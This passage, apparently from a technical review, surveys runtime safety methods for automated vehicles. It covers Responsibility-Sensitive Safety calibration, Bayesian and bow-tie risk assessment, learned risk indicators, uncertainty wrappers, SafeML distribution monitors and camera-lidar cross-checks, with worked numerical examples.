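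This is good evidence that a car which obeys RSS will drive differently from the cars around it, but weak evidence that the shorter distances are safe, because a driver can follow too closely for years without the car in front ever braking at full force. A test of safety needs near-accidents. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) extracted 5,923 normal and 223 safety-critical car-following scenarios from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai, to evaluate the original rule and a modified one on both kinds. Separating them is sensible because a shorter distance can do well in thousands of normal scenarios and still fail in the safety-critical ones.

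### Calibration

Researchers have therefore tried to fit the parameters to data. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) treats this as an optimisation problem, using data from Los Angeles. It compares safe driving with safety-critical driving, so it does not need a large number of collisions. The Shanghai work continued with *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), which calls the original rule overly conservative. It aims to shorten the distance without affecting safety, partly by replacing the maximum acceleration, the term that Intel found so restrictive.

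*SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts how other road users will move, infers their acceleration and braking limits from their recorded movements, because these limits vary with the road surface, the weather, the vehicle and the style of driving. This is reasonable for a forecast but would be risky as the basis for an emergency brake. A recording of a car braking only gently doesn't show how hard it could brake, and an estimate of *b₂* that is too low makes the safe distance too short.

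Regulators can also set a benchmark without fitting anything to an individual car. UN Regulation 157 (2021), which covers automated driving on motorways, includes two driver models for this purpose. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models define which accidents count as preventable, and that the automated system is expected to avoid those.

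### The objection that people interact

Better parameters would answer only part of the criticism. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, object that RSS neither adapts its parameters to the scenario nor considers the risk of perception errors, which can make a vehicle unsafe as well as slow. Schneider and colleagues object that both TTC and RSS ignore how road users respond to one another. A driver who wants to merge into dense traffic moves towards a gap that is too small and watches whether the car behind makes room, which is a mistake if judged only by distance and speed. A vehicle that never merges this way may wait at the end of the slip road until the traffic clears, and Schneider and colleagues doubt that such caution necessarily improves safety.

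The critics and defenders of RSS disagree about its practice of comparing the vehicle with each other road user separately. RSS works out a limit on acceleration for each pair and applies the strictest. This keeps the limits simple to compute, and the induction proof relies on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if the rule also required a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at once. Masson describes the same conflict between two safety rules. Resolving it would mean considering all the vehicles together and using a different kind of proof. It is therefore hard to add interaction between road users to RSS without giving up the verification.

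The trade-off suits the delivery vehicle's cage, which has to stop for a pedestrian 13 m away on a dry road whether or not she would have stepped back. At 40 m, it matters a lot whether she has seen the vehicle and is waiting for it to pass, and judging that takes a probabilistic model of how people behave.

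## Estimating how risk changes with the situation

A bus waiting across the road can affect whether a pedestrian 40 m ahead steps into the lane, but distance and speed do not show this. Richer methods of dynamic risk assessment try to include such context. They still perform the three subtasks that Schneider and colleagues find in every method: choosing features of the situation, projecting them forward and rating the outcome. Time to collision does this with a gap, two speeds and the assumption that the speeds stay the same. Richer methods can add context as extra features, or as several possible futures with a probability for each.

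The models range from yes-or-no rules written by experts to deep neural networks trained on data. Driving software can also use the rating at different points. Some planners use it as a constraint while they work out a path, and others have a separate check that rejects an unsafe path once it is ready. A third group of methods assesses the situation without considering a particular path and adjusts the planner's settings, such as its minimum distance. The delivery vehicle's loop works this way.

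### SINADRA and the pedestrian at the kerb

Schneider and colleagues trace their work to a 2020 dissertation by Patrik Feth, which classified the methods of dynamic risk assessment and rated collision risks with measures of severity and controllability. The measures had to work in any situation, so they left out road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the way road users respond to one another. In *SINADRA* (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed a framework that includes these influences and is meant to imitate how people reason about risk when their knowledge is uncertain.

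SINADRA uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity, such as the weather or a pedestrian's intention, and each arrow stands for an influence. Each node has a table listing its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it. Once the vehicle has observed some of these quantities, SINADRA applies the rules of probability to update its estimates of the others.

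*Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) presents open-source software that implements the idea in four steps. The software identifies the class of situation, uses the Bayesian network to predict what another road user intends, converts the intentions into a distribution of possible paths, and rates the risk. The team demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front will brake. Most other methods predict behaviour from movement, so they can react only once the vehicle in front has begun to slow. SINADRA uses earlier causes, such as a red light further up the road, so it can predict that braking is likely before it starts.

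The delivery vehicle can illustrate the arithmetic, again with invented figures. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians at a certain kerb step out before the vehicle has passed. A bus is now waiting at the stop opposite, and this is six times as likely when a pedestrian is about to step out as when she is going to stay. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six:

*0.02/0.98 × 6 = 0.122*, which is a probability of *0.122/1.122 ≈ 11%*

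For a collision, the vehicle must also be unable to stop in time. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 m ahead and equally likely to step out at any point of the vehicle's approach. The vehicle needs 13 m to stop from 10 m/s on a dry road, so it cannot stop in time if she steps out during the last 13 of the 20 m. If she steps out, the chance of this is 65%. Multiplying that by the probability that she steps out gives the chance of hitting her.

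| Situation | She steps out | Vehicle cannot stop | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bus, 10 m/s, dry | 2% | 65% | 1.3% |
| Bus, 10 m/s, dry | 11% | 65% | 7.1% |
| Bus, 10 m/s, wet | 11% | 98% | 10.7% |
| Bus, 5 m/s, dry | 11% | 20% | 2.2% |

A rule based on stopping distance would treat the first two rows alike. The network's estimates justify slowing down while the pedestrian is still on the pavement. Slowing also reduces the risk by more than the last column shows, because a slower impact does less harm.

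Multiplying odds is safe only if each clue adds something new. Suppose the pedestrian is also looking at the bus, and this too is six times as likely if she is about to cross. Multiplying again would raise the probability to 42%. But people look at a bus partly because it is there, so the second clue repeats some of the first. In a Bayesian network, an arrow from the bus to the pedestrian's gaze prevents this double counting. The table for her gaze then has separate entries for when a bus is present and when it isn't.

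These tables are a good reason to prefer a Bayesian network to a neural network where both would work, because a safety engineer who doubts the factor of six can find it, ask where it came from and change it. Reich and Trapp outline a process for building and assuring such networks for different operational design domains. Some of the numbers can still come from data. Schneider and colleagues mention a network for predicting lane changes that a student trained on recorded traffic. They also mention a later use of SINADRA in a logistics system with mobile robots.

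### ReSonAte and the vehicle's own defences

SINADRA is mainly about what other people will do. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) focus on how well the vehicle's own protection is currently working. They note that researchers had already shown that dynamic risk estimation works in avionics and medicine. But these techniques often assign a risk to every possible state of the system, and the number of states quickly becomes too large. For example, twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million states.

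ReSonAte starts from a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of hazard analysis. The diagram shows threats on the left, the "top event" at which control over the hazard is lost in the middle, and consequences on the right, with barriers on the lines between them. In the team's simulated car, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the way. The top event is that the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, and the consequence is a collision. The learned controller is the barrier before the top event, and a radar-based automatic emergency brake is the barrier after it.

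The calculation follows the lines from left to right:

*R(top) = R₁·(1 − p₁) + R₂·(1 − p₂)*

*R(collision) = R(top)·(1 − p₃)*

Here *R₁* and *R₂* are the rates at which the two threats occur, *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities that the learned controller handles each, and *p₃* is the probability that the emergency brake prevents the collision. The equations stay the same while the car drives, but the probabilities change with the reports from the car's monitors. Six detectors check three cameras for blur and blockage, and a seventh monitor measures how unfamiliar the images are. Rain and radar faults lower *p₃*.

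Suppose that the delivery vehicle encounters something in its lane once every two minutes, that its learned controller avoids a collision 99% of the time, and that the brake prevents one in 95% of the remaining cases. The collision rate is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00025 per minute, or one collision in about 67 hours. If a camera blurs and the controller succeeds only 90% of the time, the interval shrinks to less than seven hours. If rain also reduces the brake's success rate to 80%, the interval falls to 100 minutes. The vehicle should slow down or stop well before the risk gets that high.

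The team estimated the probabilities from simulations in which only one threat could occur. For the learned controller, they used 300 scenes with a slow or stationary vehicle in the lane and counted how often the top event followed. If a condition such as a blurred left camera was present in *n* scenes and the controller failed in *k* of them, the estimated probability of failure under that condition is *(k + 1)/(n + 2)*. The team calculated this separately for each condition, then combined the results by assuming that the conditions are independent. This requires far less data than estimating every combination, since the six camera detectors alone have 64 possible combinations of readings. The team used the same probabilities for pedestrians as for vehicles, after observing that the controller recognised both about equally well.

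### How well ReSonAte's estimates matched the collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimates in CARLA on 46 scenes with varying cloud, rain and standing water, some of them with artificial glare, blur or blocked cameras. They report 608 results from one-minute simulations. The car drove badly, averaging 0.829 collisions per minute, so there were enough collisions to test the estimates against. Scenes with a higher estimated rate had more collisions. Up to an estimate of one collision per minute, the estimates were fairly close to the observed numbers on average. Above that, they were too high.

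The team also compared ReSonAte with a fixed collision rate, using the log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the observed results. ReSonAte scored better, at −709.8 against −740.7, even though the fixed rate was the true average over all the runs, which nobody could have known in advance. The difference of 30.9 is far too large to be due to chance if the runs are independent. However, ReSonAte made each of the 608 results only about 5% more probable on average. The method clearly detects changes in risk, but it does not capture most of what determined whether a particular run ended in a collision.

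The team reports that the risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds on average, excluding the monitors that supply its inputs. The monitors lengthened the car's processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds on a desktop computer with four graphics cards, mostly because of the detector for unfamiliar images. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle would travel nearly 2 m further in each cycle. A designer would have to run the monitors in parallel with the controller or allow for the delay in the stopping distance.

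A second test used a simulated underwater robot that follows a pipeline. The team derived the probabilities from 350 simulations with obstacles of various sizes and failing thrusters. In the team's example, the estimated likelihood of a collision rises to 0.25 when one thruster drops to 60% efficiency, then falls to 0.15 after the robot redistributes the work among its thrusters. The estimate moves in the right direction, but the team had not yet compared it with collisions over a large number of runs.

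The weakest assumption in the bow-tie is that barriers fail independently. Suppose the learned controller fails in 10% of cases and the brake in 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 2% of cases. If the brake fails whenever the controller does, both fail in 10% of cases, and the true collision rate is five times the estimate. ReSonAte can account for a common cause that its monitors measure, such as rain, but not for one that no one put in the model, such as a splash of mud that covers both a camera and the radar.

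### Learning the risk from data

SINADRA and ReSonAte both need people to draw a diagram. A learned estimator uses examples instead, and the hard part is deciding the correct answer for each one.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate risk from images in the computer game Grand Theft Auto V. They placed two virtual cameras on a car and gave the network the left image and a map of the shifts between the two images, which indicate distance. A separate tool calculated the risk value the network was trained to predict, which was the inverse of the time headway to the nearest vehicle. The team chose this simple measure, which exaggerates the risk, because a more realistic one would have rated so few scenes as risky that they would have needed many more images.

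With a threshold of 1.5 s between critical and uncritical, the network classified 72.87% of the 106,170 scenes correctly. A program that always answered "critical" would have scored 72.3%, because 76,789 of the scenes were critical. The network missed 13% of the critical scenes and raised a false alarm in 65% of the uncritical ones, even though these results include the scenes it was trained on. Feth and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to the tool counting vehicles beside the car that the camera couldn't see. They say the network is far from usable in a safety-critical context.

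In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) propose a learned indicator that uses sensor readings such as speed, distance and pedal position to predict severity and controllability, two of the three ratings that determine an automotive safety integrity level. They demonstrate it in two simulated situations. In one, a car accelerates by mistake towards the vehicle ahead, and in the other, it brakes for no reason with another vehicle behind. They conclude that the indicator captured the changes in risk accurately, but they give no accuracy figure and do not compare it with another method. They also concede that neural networks cannot provide explanations for their predictions.

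In the doctoral thesis *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, Patel (2024) simulated a car with adaptive cruise control on a motorway and compared four kinds of model for rating severity and controllability. Two methods based on decision trees reached 99.9% accuracy for both ratings, a support vector machine about 99%, and a neural network 91% for severity and 87% for controllability.

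These results are much less impressive than they look, because the correct answers came from a table of thresholds. For example, a time to collision below 5 s always means the highest severity. All three quantities in the table, including time to collision, are also inputs to the models. The models therefore only had to learn a table that an engineer could have programmed directly, and decision trees are well suited to this because they work by thresholds. Patel's analysis found that the inputs used in the table mattered most for the predictions. Safety engineers may also revise the thresholds if a model fails to reach 99%, which makes agreement easier to achieve but doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

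The table itself looks doubtful because it rates a larger minimum distance needed to avoid a crash as safer. Patel calculates this distance with the formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A larger actual gap between two cars is safer, but a larger required gap means the situation is more dangerous. For two stationary cars, the formula gives about 3 m, and the table assigns anything below 10 m to the worst class for both severity and controllability, a problem that training on these labels would not reveal.

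### Forecasting a measurable limit

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, avoid the problem of labels by predicting something that instruments can measure later. In their first case, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centreline, so the safety metric is the actual distance minus 5 m, and a value of zero or more is a violation. The second case is a car that keeps to its lane.

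The forecaster receives recent values of the metric, recent outputs of the learned component and the operating conditions, such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It predicts a probability distribution for the metric over the next few moments, and the monitor uses the unfavourable end of that distribution. Suppose the aircraft will most likely be 4 m from the centreline in three seconds, but has a 5% chance of being more than 5 m away. A monitor that uses the worst 5% would raise a warning, even though the most likely distance is acceptable.

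Sharifi and colleagues compared four deep-learning forecasters on simulated data, using more than 7,500 hours of graphics-processor time. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that combines fixed conditions with changing measurements, was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, and they judged its delay and computing demands acceptable. "Imminent" means within the system's minimum reaction time, so a warning leaves little extra time to respond.

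The approach has two practical advantages. It treats the learned component as a black box, which suits manufacturers who buy their perception software from a supplier. It also ignores harmless mistakes. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck is in no danger if it keeps a safe distance. A detector for unfamiliar images might still raise an alarm, but a forecast of the distance would not.

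### Whether the percentages are right

A risk estimate is calibrated if the events it rates at 11% happen about 11% of the time. An uncalibrated estimate can still rank situations correctly by risk, which may be enough for choosing the safer of two routes. A rule such as "slow down if the risk of a collision exceeds 1%" requires a calibrated estimate.

The base rate is often the hardest part to get right. If 0.2% of pedestrians at the kerb step out rather than 2%, the collision risk with the bus waiting and the vehicle at 10 m/s is 0.8% rather than 7.1%. A tenfold error in the base rate therefore makes the risk estimate wrong by almost as much, however good the evidence about the bus. The base rate also varies between a school street in the morning and an industrial estate at night, so a figure from one place may not hold in another.

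Training data can also distort base rates. In Feth and colleagues' game, 72% of scenes counted as critical, far more than in ordinary driving. Patel generated artificial examples of the rarer classes so that the models would learn to recognise them too. In his data, these were the mildest classes, which should be the most common on real roads. Balancing helps a model recognise every class, but the model then learns artificial frequencies, so engineers have to correct its output before they can read it as a probability.

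A more basic difficulty is that rare accidents take many simulated scenes to measure. Under ReSonAte's counting rule, a controller that completes 300 scenes without a failure still has an estimated failure probability of 1/302, or 0.33%. Lowering the estimate to one in a million would take about a million scenes without a failure. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are prototypes with frequent accidents, and that random sampling will rarely find the unusual combinations of conditions that make a mature system fail. They suggest steering the simulations towards such combinations. This would produce more failures to study, but the estimates would depend on knowing how rare each combination is on the road, and on the simulator being realistic in the conditions engineers know least about.

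Engineers also cannot verify a learned estimator any better than the controller it is meant to judge. Feth and colleagues propose their network only as an addition to more conservative systems, and argue that a camera makes a useful contrast to risk estimates based on radar or laser scanners. This argument is weaker for the delivery vehicle, whose learned controller also uses a camera, because glare could mislead both. Feth and colleagues also suggest that a single network could in future output both the steering commands and the risk, which would provide even less independence. Engineers could check whether the two outputs match, but a network that has failed to detect a pedestrian may well report a low risk and drive on, so the outputs would match despite the error. Sharifi and colleagues' monitor is easier to check on the runway, because satellite positioning supplies the actual distance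 from the centreline and soon reveals a poor forecast.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the vehicle may use the estimate. If it may only tighten limits that are already safe in the worst case, an error mostly causes delay, and the estimator does not need high safety integrity. But Reich and Trapp hope to improve performance whenever conditions are better than the worst case. This requires relaxing the limits when the estimate is low, so an estimate that is too low can cause a collision.

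## Checking whether learned perception can be trusted at this moment

Every risk estimate depends on what the vehicle perceives. If the camera software places a pedestrian at 40 m when she is 20 m away, the stopping-distance formula and the Bayesian network will both underestimate the risk. Schneider and colleagues define the uncertainty of a learned component as the likelihood that its output deviates in a particular way from the correct output. The kind of deviation matters because failing to detect a pedestrian can kill her, while mistaking her for a cyclist makes little difference to braking.

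While driving, the vehicle has no correct answer to compare its perception against, so it needs indirect evidence that its perception may be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues sort external monitors by whether they inspect the network's input, internal signals or output. A second sensor allows a further check.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The quality of the input is often a good clue. A camera detects pedestrians less reliably in rain, in the dark and through a dirty lens, and the vehicle can measure some of these conditions separately, for example with a rain sensor. Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer's institute for experimental software engineering use such measurements in their uncertainty wrapper, which treats the network as a black box and gives an upper bound on the probability that its current output is wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based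 Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the procedure:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the network is supposed to work, and choose measurable factors that affect it, such as rain or the distance to the pedestrian.
2. They run the network on labelled images and record the factors for each image and whether the output was correct.
3. A program builds a decision tree, which splits the images by one factor at a time into groups with similar error rates.
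4. The engineers sort a second, representative set of images with the same tree, count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
5. On the road, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and reports its bound. It also allows for the chance that the vehicle has left the intended conditions, which it may judge from its satellite position.

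The second set is necessary because the program chose the splits that looked best on the first one. The table shows invented results for the delivery vehicle.

| Conditions | Test cases | Pedestrians missed | Observed rate | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clean lens | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.46% |
| Day, rain | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Night, dirty lens | 200 | 12 | 6% | 11% |

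An engineer can read the tree and question any of its splits. Because the wrapper needs no access to the network, it also works outside driving. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies it to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells.

One weakness is that the groups have sharp cutoffs. If the tree splits at a distance of 15 m, the bound may jump as a pedestrian moves from 14.9 m to 15.1 m, and a planner that ties the vehicle's speed to the bound could switch back and forth between speeds. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian images. All five softened the jumps but were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising.

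### How many test cases a bound needs

Suppose that a network misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each case and that the cases are independent. It then gets through *n* cases without a miss with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The upper bound at 99% confidence is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 1% of the time. For 1,000 cases:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01*, so *p = 1 − 0.01^(1/1000) ≈ 0.46%*

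A perfect score in 1,000 tests is therefore compatible with one miss in about 220 encounters. To support a bound of 0.01%, the engineers need *ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999*, or about 46,000 cases without a miss. If there is one miss, they need about 66,000. Every group in the tree needs its own cases, so a finer tree gives more specific bounds but requires much more data.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through a larger example, a component that detects stop signs. The component may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. To reach that confidence in a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149, even though 0.2% of the images would be 200.

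A more realistic calculation includes the time the vehicle spends outside the intended conditions, which may be 0.05%. Since nobody can test everything that might happen there, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails. In the example, a monitor detects 85 of about 200 component failures during driving. This supports a detection rate of at least 30%, which slightly more than offsets the assumed failures. Checking the satellite position also helps, because half of the out-of-scope cases come from driving abroad. The table shows the failure bound that testing must still achieve after each step.

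| Considered so far | Labels all correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Possible use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor that detects at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Check of satellite position | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Wrong labels cancel out the combined benefit of the monitor and the position check. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the first test must have fewer than 64 misses, because each wrong label might hide a real miss. A manufacturer might therefore benefit more from rechecking its test labels than from improving its monitor.

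### SafeML

The wrapper depends on engineers knowing which conditions cause trouble. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes a monitor for classifiers that checks for any change in the statistics of the input. During training, the monitor stores the distribution of each input feature for each class, such as each type of traffic sign. On the road, it collects recent inputs, sorts them by the class the network has assigned to them and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. The vehicle continues to use the network if the distance is small, but switches to an alternative or calls for a person if it is large.

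One of the distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

*D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|*

Here *F₁(x)* is the share of training values no greater than *x*, *F₂(x)* is the same share for the recent values, and the maximum is over all *x*. Suppose 20% of the delivery vehicle's training images are darker than a certain brightness, but 75% of the recent ones are, probably because night is falling. The distance is then at least 0.55.

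Aslansefat and colleagues also used such distances to estimate how accurate a classifier is. Using a combined distance measure, they estimated that five classifiers were between 98.6% and 99.7% accurate on one artificial data set. The estimates were close for four of them, whose lowest accuracy in ten rounds of testing was at least 97.5%. The accuracy of the fifth, a linear method unsuited to the data, fell as low as 51%. The distance describes the data, so it cannot show that a classifier was poor from the start.

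In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues require a classifier's accuracy to be demonstrated before use. Their method, SafeML II, handles images and ignores distances from the training data that could be due to chance. They tried it on 450 images of a 60 km/h sign, 15 of which the network had misread, and found that the misread images differed from the training data mostly in the middle, where the number is. But Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) say in *Keep your Distance* that the test compared images already known to be misread with random training images. The test is evidence that the two groups differ, but it doesn't measure how often a car would detect misread images by itself.

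Farhad and colleagues address how many samples the buffer needs and where to set the threshold, which the earlier work left to the user. They used power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a classifier in the CARLA simulator that labels driving as safe, moderate or dangerous, the test needed 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or 4 s of driving at 30 frames per second. The delivery vehicle would travel 40 m in that time. At this buffer size, SafeML can detect fog or nightfall, but it can't detect that the network has just missed a pedestrian 20 m ahead.

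In the simulator, misclassified data were three to four times as far from the training data as correctly classified data, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The team then plotted detections against false alarms for a range of thresholds. A detection was an alarm on a batch in which all 120 classifications were wrong, and a false alarm was an alarm on a batch that was 80% correct. Batches in between, which are the hardest to judge, counted as neither. With a moderate driver, three of the four distance measures had a suitable threshold. With a dangerous driver, the trade-off between detections and false alarms was much worse. DIN SPEC 92005, a German standards document on uncertainty in machine learning, now cites SafeML, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

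### Signals inside the network

Pixel statistics can change a lot without affecting the network's decision, for example when a white van fills half the image. The signals in the last layers are closer to the decision. When Farhad and colleagues tested SafeML on German traffic signs, they measured distances between these signals instead of between raw pixels.

Their network was correct 99.73% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so they excluded one type of sign and treated it as unknown. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and a suitable threshold on the distance completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most errors were on images of the excluded sign, so the result is good evidence that such a monitor recognises an unknown sign but weak evidence that it detects ordinary mistakes on familiar ones.

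Farhad and colleagues also mention a measure by Paterson and co-authors that compares how strongly neurons near the output respond on the road and during training. Such methods only work if the manufacturer can see inside the network, which a supplier may not allow. Engineers also have to recalculate the stored values whenever they retrain the network. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) therefore calls the last-layer version of SafeML model-specific, whereas the original works with any classifier.

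### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

SafeML belongs to a large family of methods that detect out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues have argued that this is the wrong goal for a monitor, though much of the research on monitoring neural networks treats it as the main one, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. A survey by Ferreira and colleagues, which Guérin co-wrote, repeats the argument. At the time of the survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, still misclassified about 9% of test images of the same kind as its training images.

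The survey distinguishes several threats that call for different defences. A dog crossing the road is a novelty for a network that has no category for dogs, so the network cannot classify it correctly. Fog or a faulty camera degrades the image but leaves its content unchanged, and noise reduction or a backup sensor may help. A detector trained on pedestrians in summer clothes may fail to detect people in winter coats, and neither remedy will help. Someone may also paint lines on the road to deceive the network.

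A monitor's measured performance depends on whether it is tested on detecting unfamiliar images or the network's errors. Suppose the delivery vehicle records 10,000 images, of which 9,000 are familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar. The network is wrong on 1% of the familiar images (90) and 10% of the unfamiliar ones (100). A perfect detector of unfamiliar images raises 1,000 alarms, 900 of them for images the network got right, and misses 90 of the 190 errors. It would still get a perfect score in a benchmark that only tests whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images.

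Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the wrong outputs they detect, while still testing every kind of threat, since a monitor that handles fog well may handle novelties badly. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) had already compared monitors on five types of out-of-distribution data. Even a monitor with a good detection rate may not make the vehicle safer, because safety also depends on how the vehicle responds to the alarm.

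Kläs and colleagues also object that nobody can measure how many unfamiliar inputs such a detector will find. Engineers can collect a representative sample of German streets and count the false alarms, but they cannot collect a representative sample of everything else. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using the detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. In the stop-sign example, the calculation includes the satellite check because engineers can estimate how often vehicles cross the border and how reliably the check detects it. It seems right to treat SafeML like the detectors, so that a vehicle slows down when SafeML raises an alarm but does not speed up because of the absence of one.

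### Checking the output over several frames

The simplest check on the output is the network's own confidence score, but it is unreliable. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* notes that a network can be wrong with 100% confidence. Another option is to have several networks vote, as in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025). That paper lists failures including a misread sign, no output and faulty hardware. Voting can correct a misreading if most of the networks read the sign correctly, but it cannot correct for a broken camera that they all share.

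A vehicle can also combine one network's outputs over time without extra hardware, but it is hard to work out how certain the combined answer is. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever hid a pedestrian in the first frame, such as fog or dirt on the lens, is usually still there in the third. If errors were independent, a network that is wrong on 8% of frames would be wrong on three in a row only 0.05% of the time. Assuming independence therefore makes the combined answer look more certain than it is. For the same reason, engineers who test a network on 46,000 frames of a few pedestrians have far fewer than 46,000 independent cases.

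Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested majority voting over successive frames on 1,307 image series from a German traffic-sign data set, each showing one sign as a car approaches. They added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, and used sequences of ten frames for calibration and testing. The network misread 7.89% of individual frames. A majority vote over the frames seen so far reduced the error to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. If the errors had been independent and occurred at the same average rate, the vote after ten frames would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time.

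Their time-series wrapper adds facts about the sequence to the decision tree:

- the share of frames that agree with the current majority
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different answers the network has given
- the total certainty of the frames that agree with the majority

The tree is calibrated on whole sequences, so its bounds account for the tendency of errors to persist. The team compared it with simpler ways of estimating the uncertainty of the majority vote. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate.

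| Estimate of the vote's uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame's uncertainty | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product over all frames | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest of all frames | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest of all frames | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product, which assumes independence, is by far the most overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score than the cautious maximum. Someone choosing between the two by Brier score alone might therefore pick the more dangerous one. The wrapper scored just as well when it used only the share of agreeing frames and their total certainty.

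The time-series wrapper gave its lowest bound on error probability, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. That bound is probably too optimistic. The team calibrated the wrapper on 392 series, each reused 28 times with different weather and defects. If errors depended only on the sign, there would be 392 independent cases, and even zero errors would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The varied weather makes the copies partly independent, so the right bound is probably between 0.72% and 1.7%. The wrapper showed no overconfidence on a test set of another 392 series, which supports the method but doesn't confirm the exact bound.

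### The Dependability Cage and a second sensor

If the camera is at fault, the vehicle needs evidence from another source. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry with white sides against a bright sky, and the driver missed it too. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) cites this accident as one reason to monitor perception. The paper's Dependability Cage compares camera data with data from a laser scanner, which measures distance with its own light and so does not depend on contrast with the sky.

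The check has four steps:

1. One network analyses the camera images and another the laser scans. Each produces a list of objects with their class, size, distance, time of measurement and confidence.
2. A component called Safe Zone calculates the area in which the two must agree. It uses the vehicle's speed, steering angle, dimensions, acceleration and deceleration, and extends the area in the direction of travel.
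3. A validator removes all objects outside this area from both lists.
4. It compares what remains. If the differences exceed thresholds that engineers derived from a hazard analysis, it marks the perception as invalid, and another component triggers a response.

The zone prevents many pointless alarms. For the delivery vehicle at 10 m/s on a dry road, the zone has to extend beyond the 13 m stopping distance to allow for the time the comparison takes, but the check can ignore a disagreement about a bush 60 m away. The thresholds also have to allow for sensors measuring at different times. If the scan is 0.1 s older than the image, a stationary pedestrian will appear 1 m further away in the scan.

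The team tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory, using predefined scenarios, and assessed the results qualitatively. The test shows that the comparison can run on a moving vehicle, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates for street driving.

Both object lists come from learned networks, so both may miss the same objects. Suppose the camera network misses 1% of pedestrians and the laser network misses 2%. If the misses are independent, exactly one network misses about 3% of pedestrians, and the monitor detects these cases because the lists disagree. Both networks miss another 0.02%, which the monitor can't detect. Now suppose half of the camera network's misses have a cause that also makes the laser network miss, such as a person lying on the road when neither training set included one. Both networks then miss at least 0.5% of pedestrians, 25 times as many as if the misses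 were independent.

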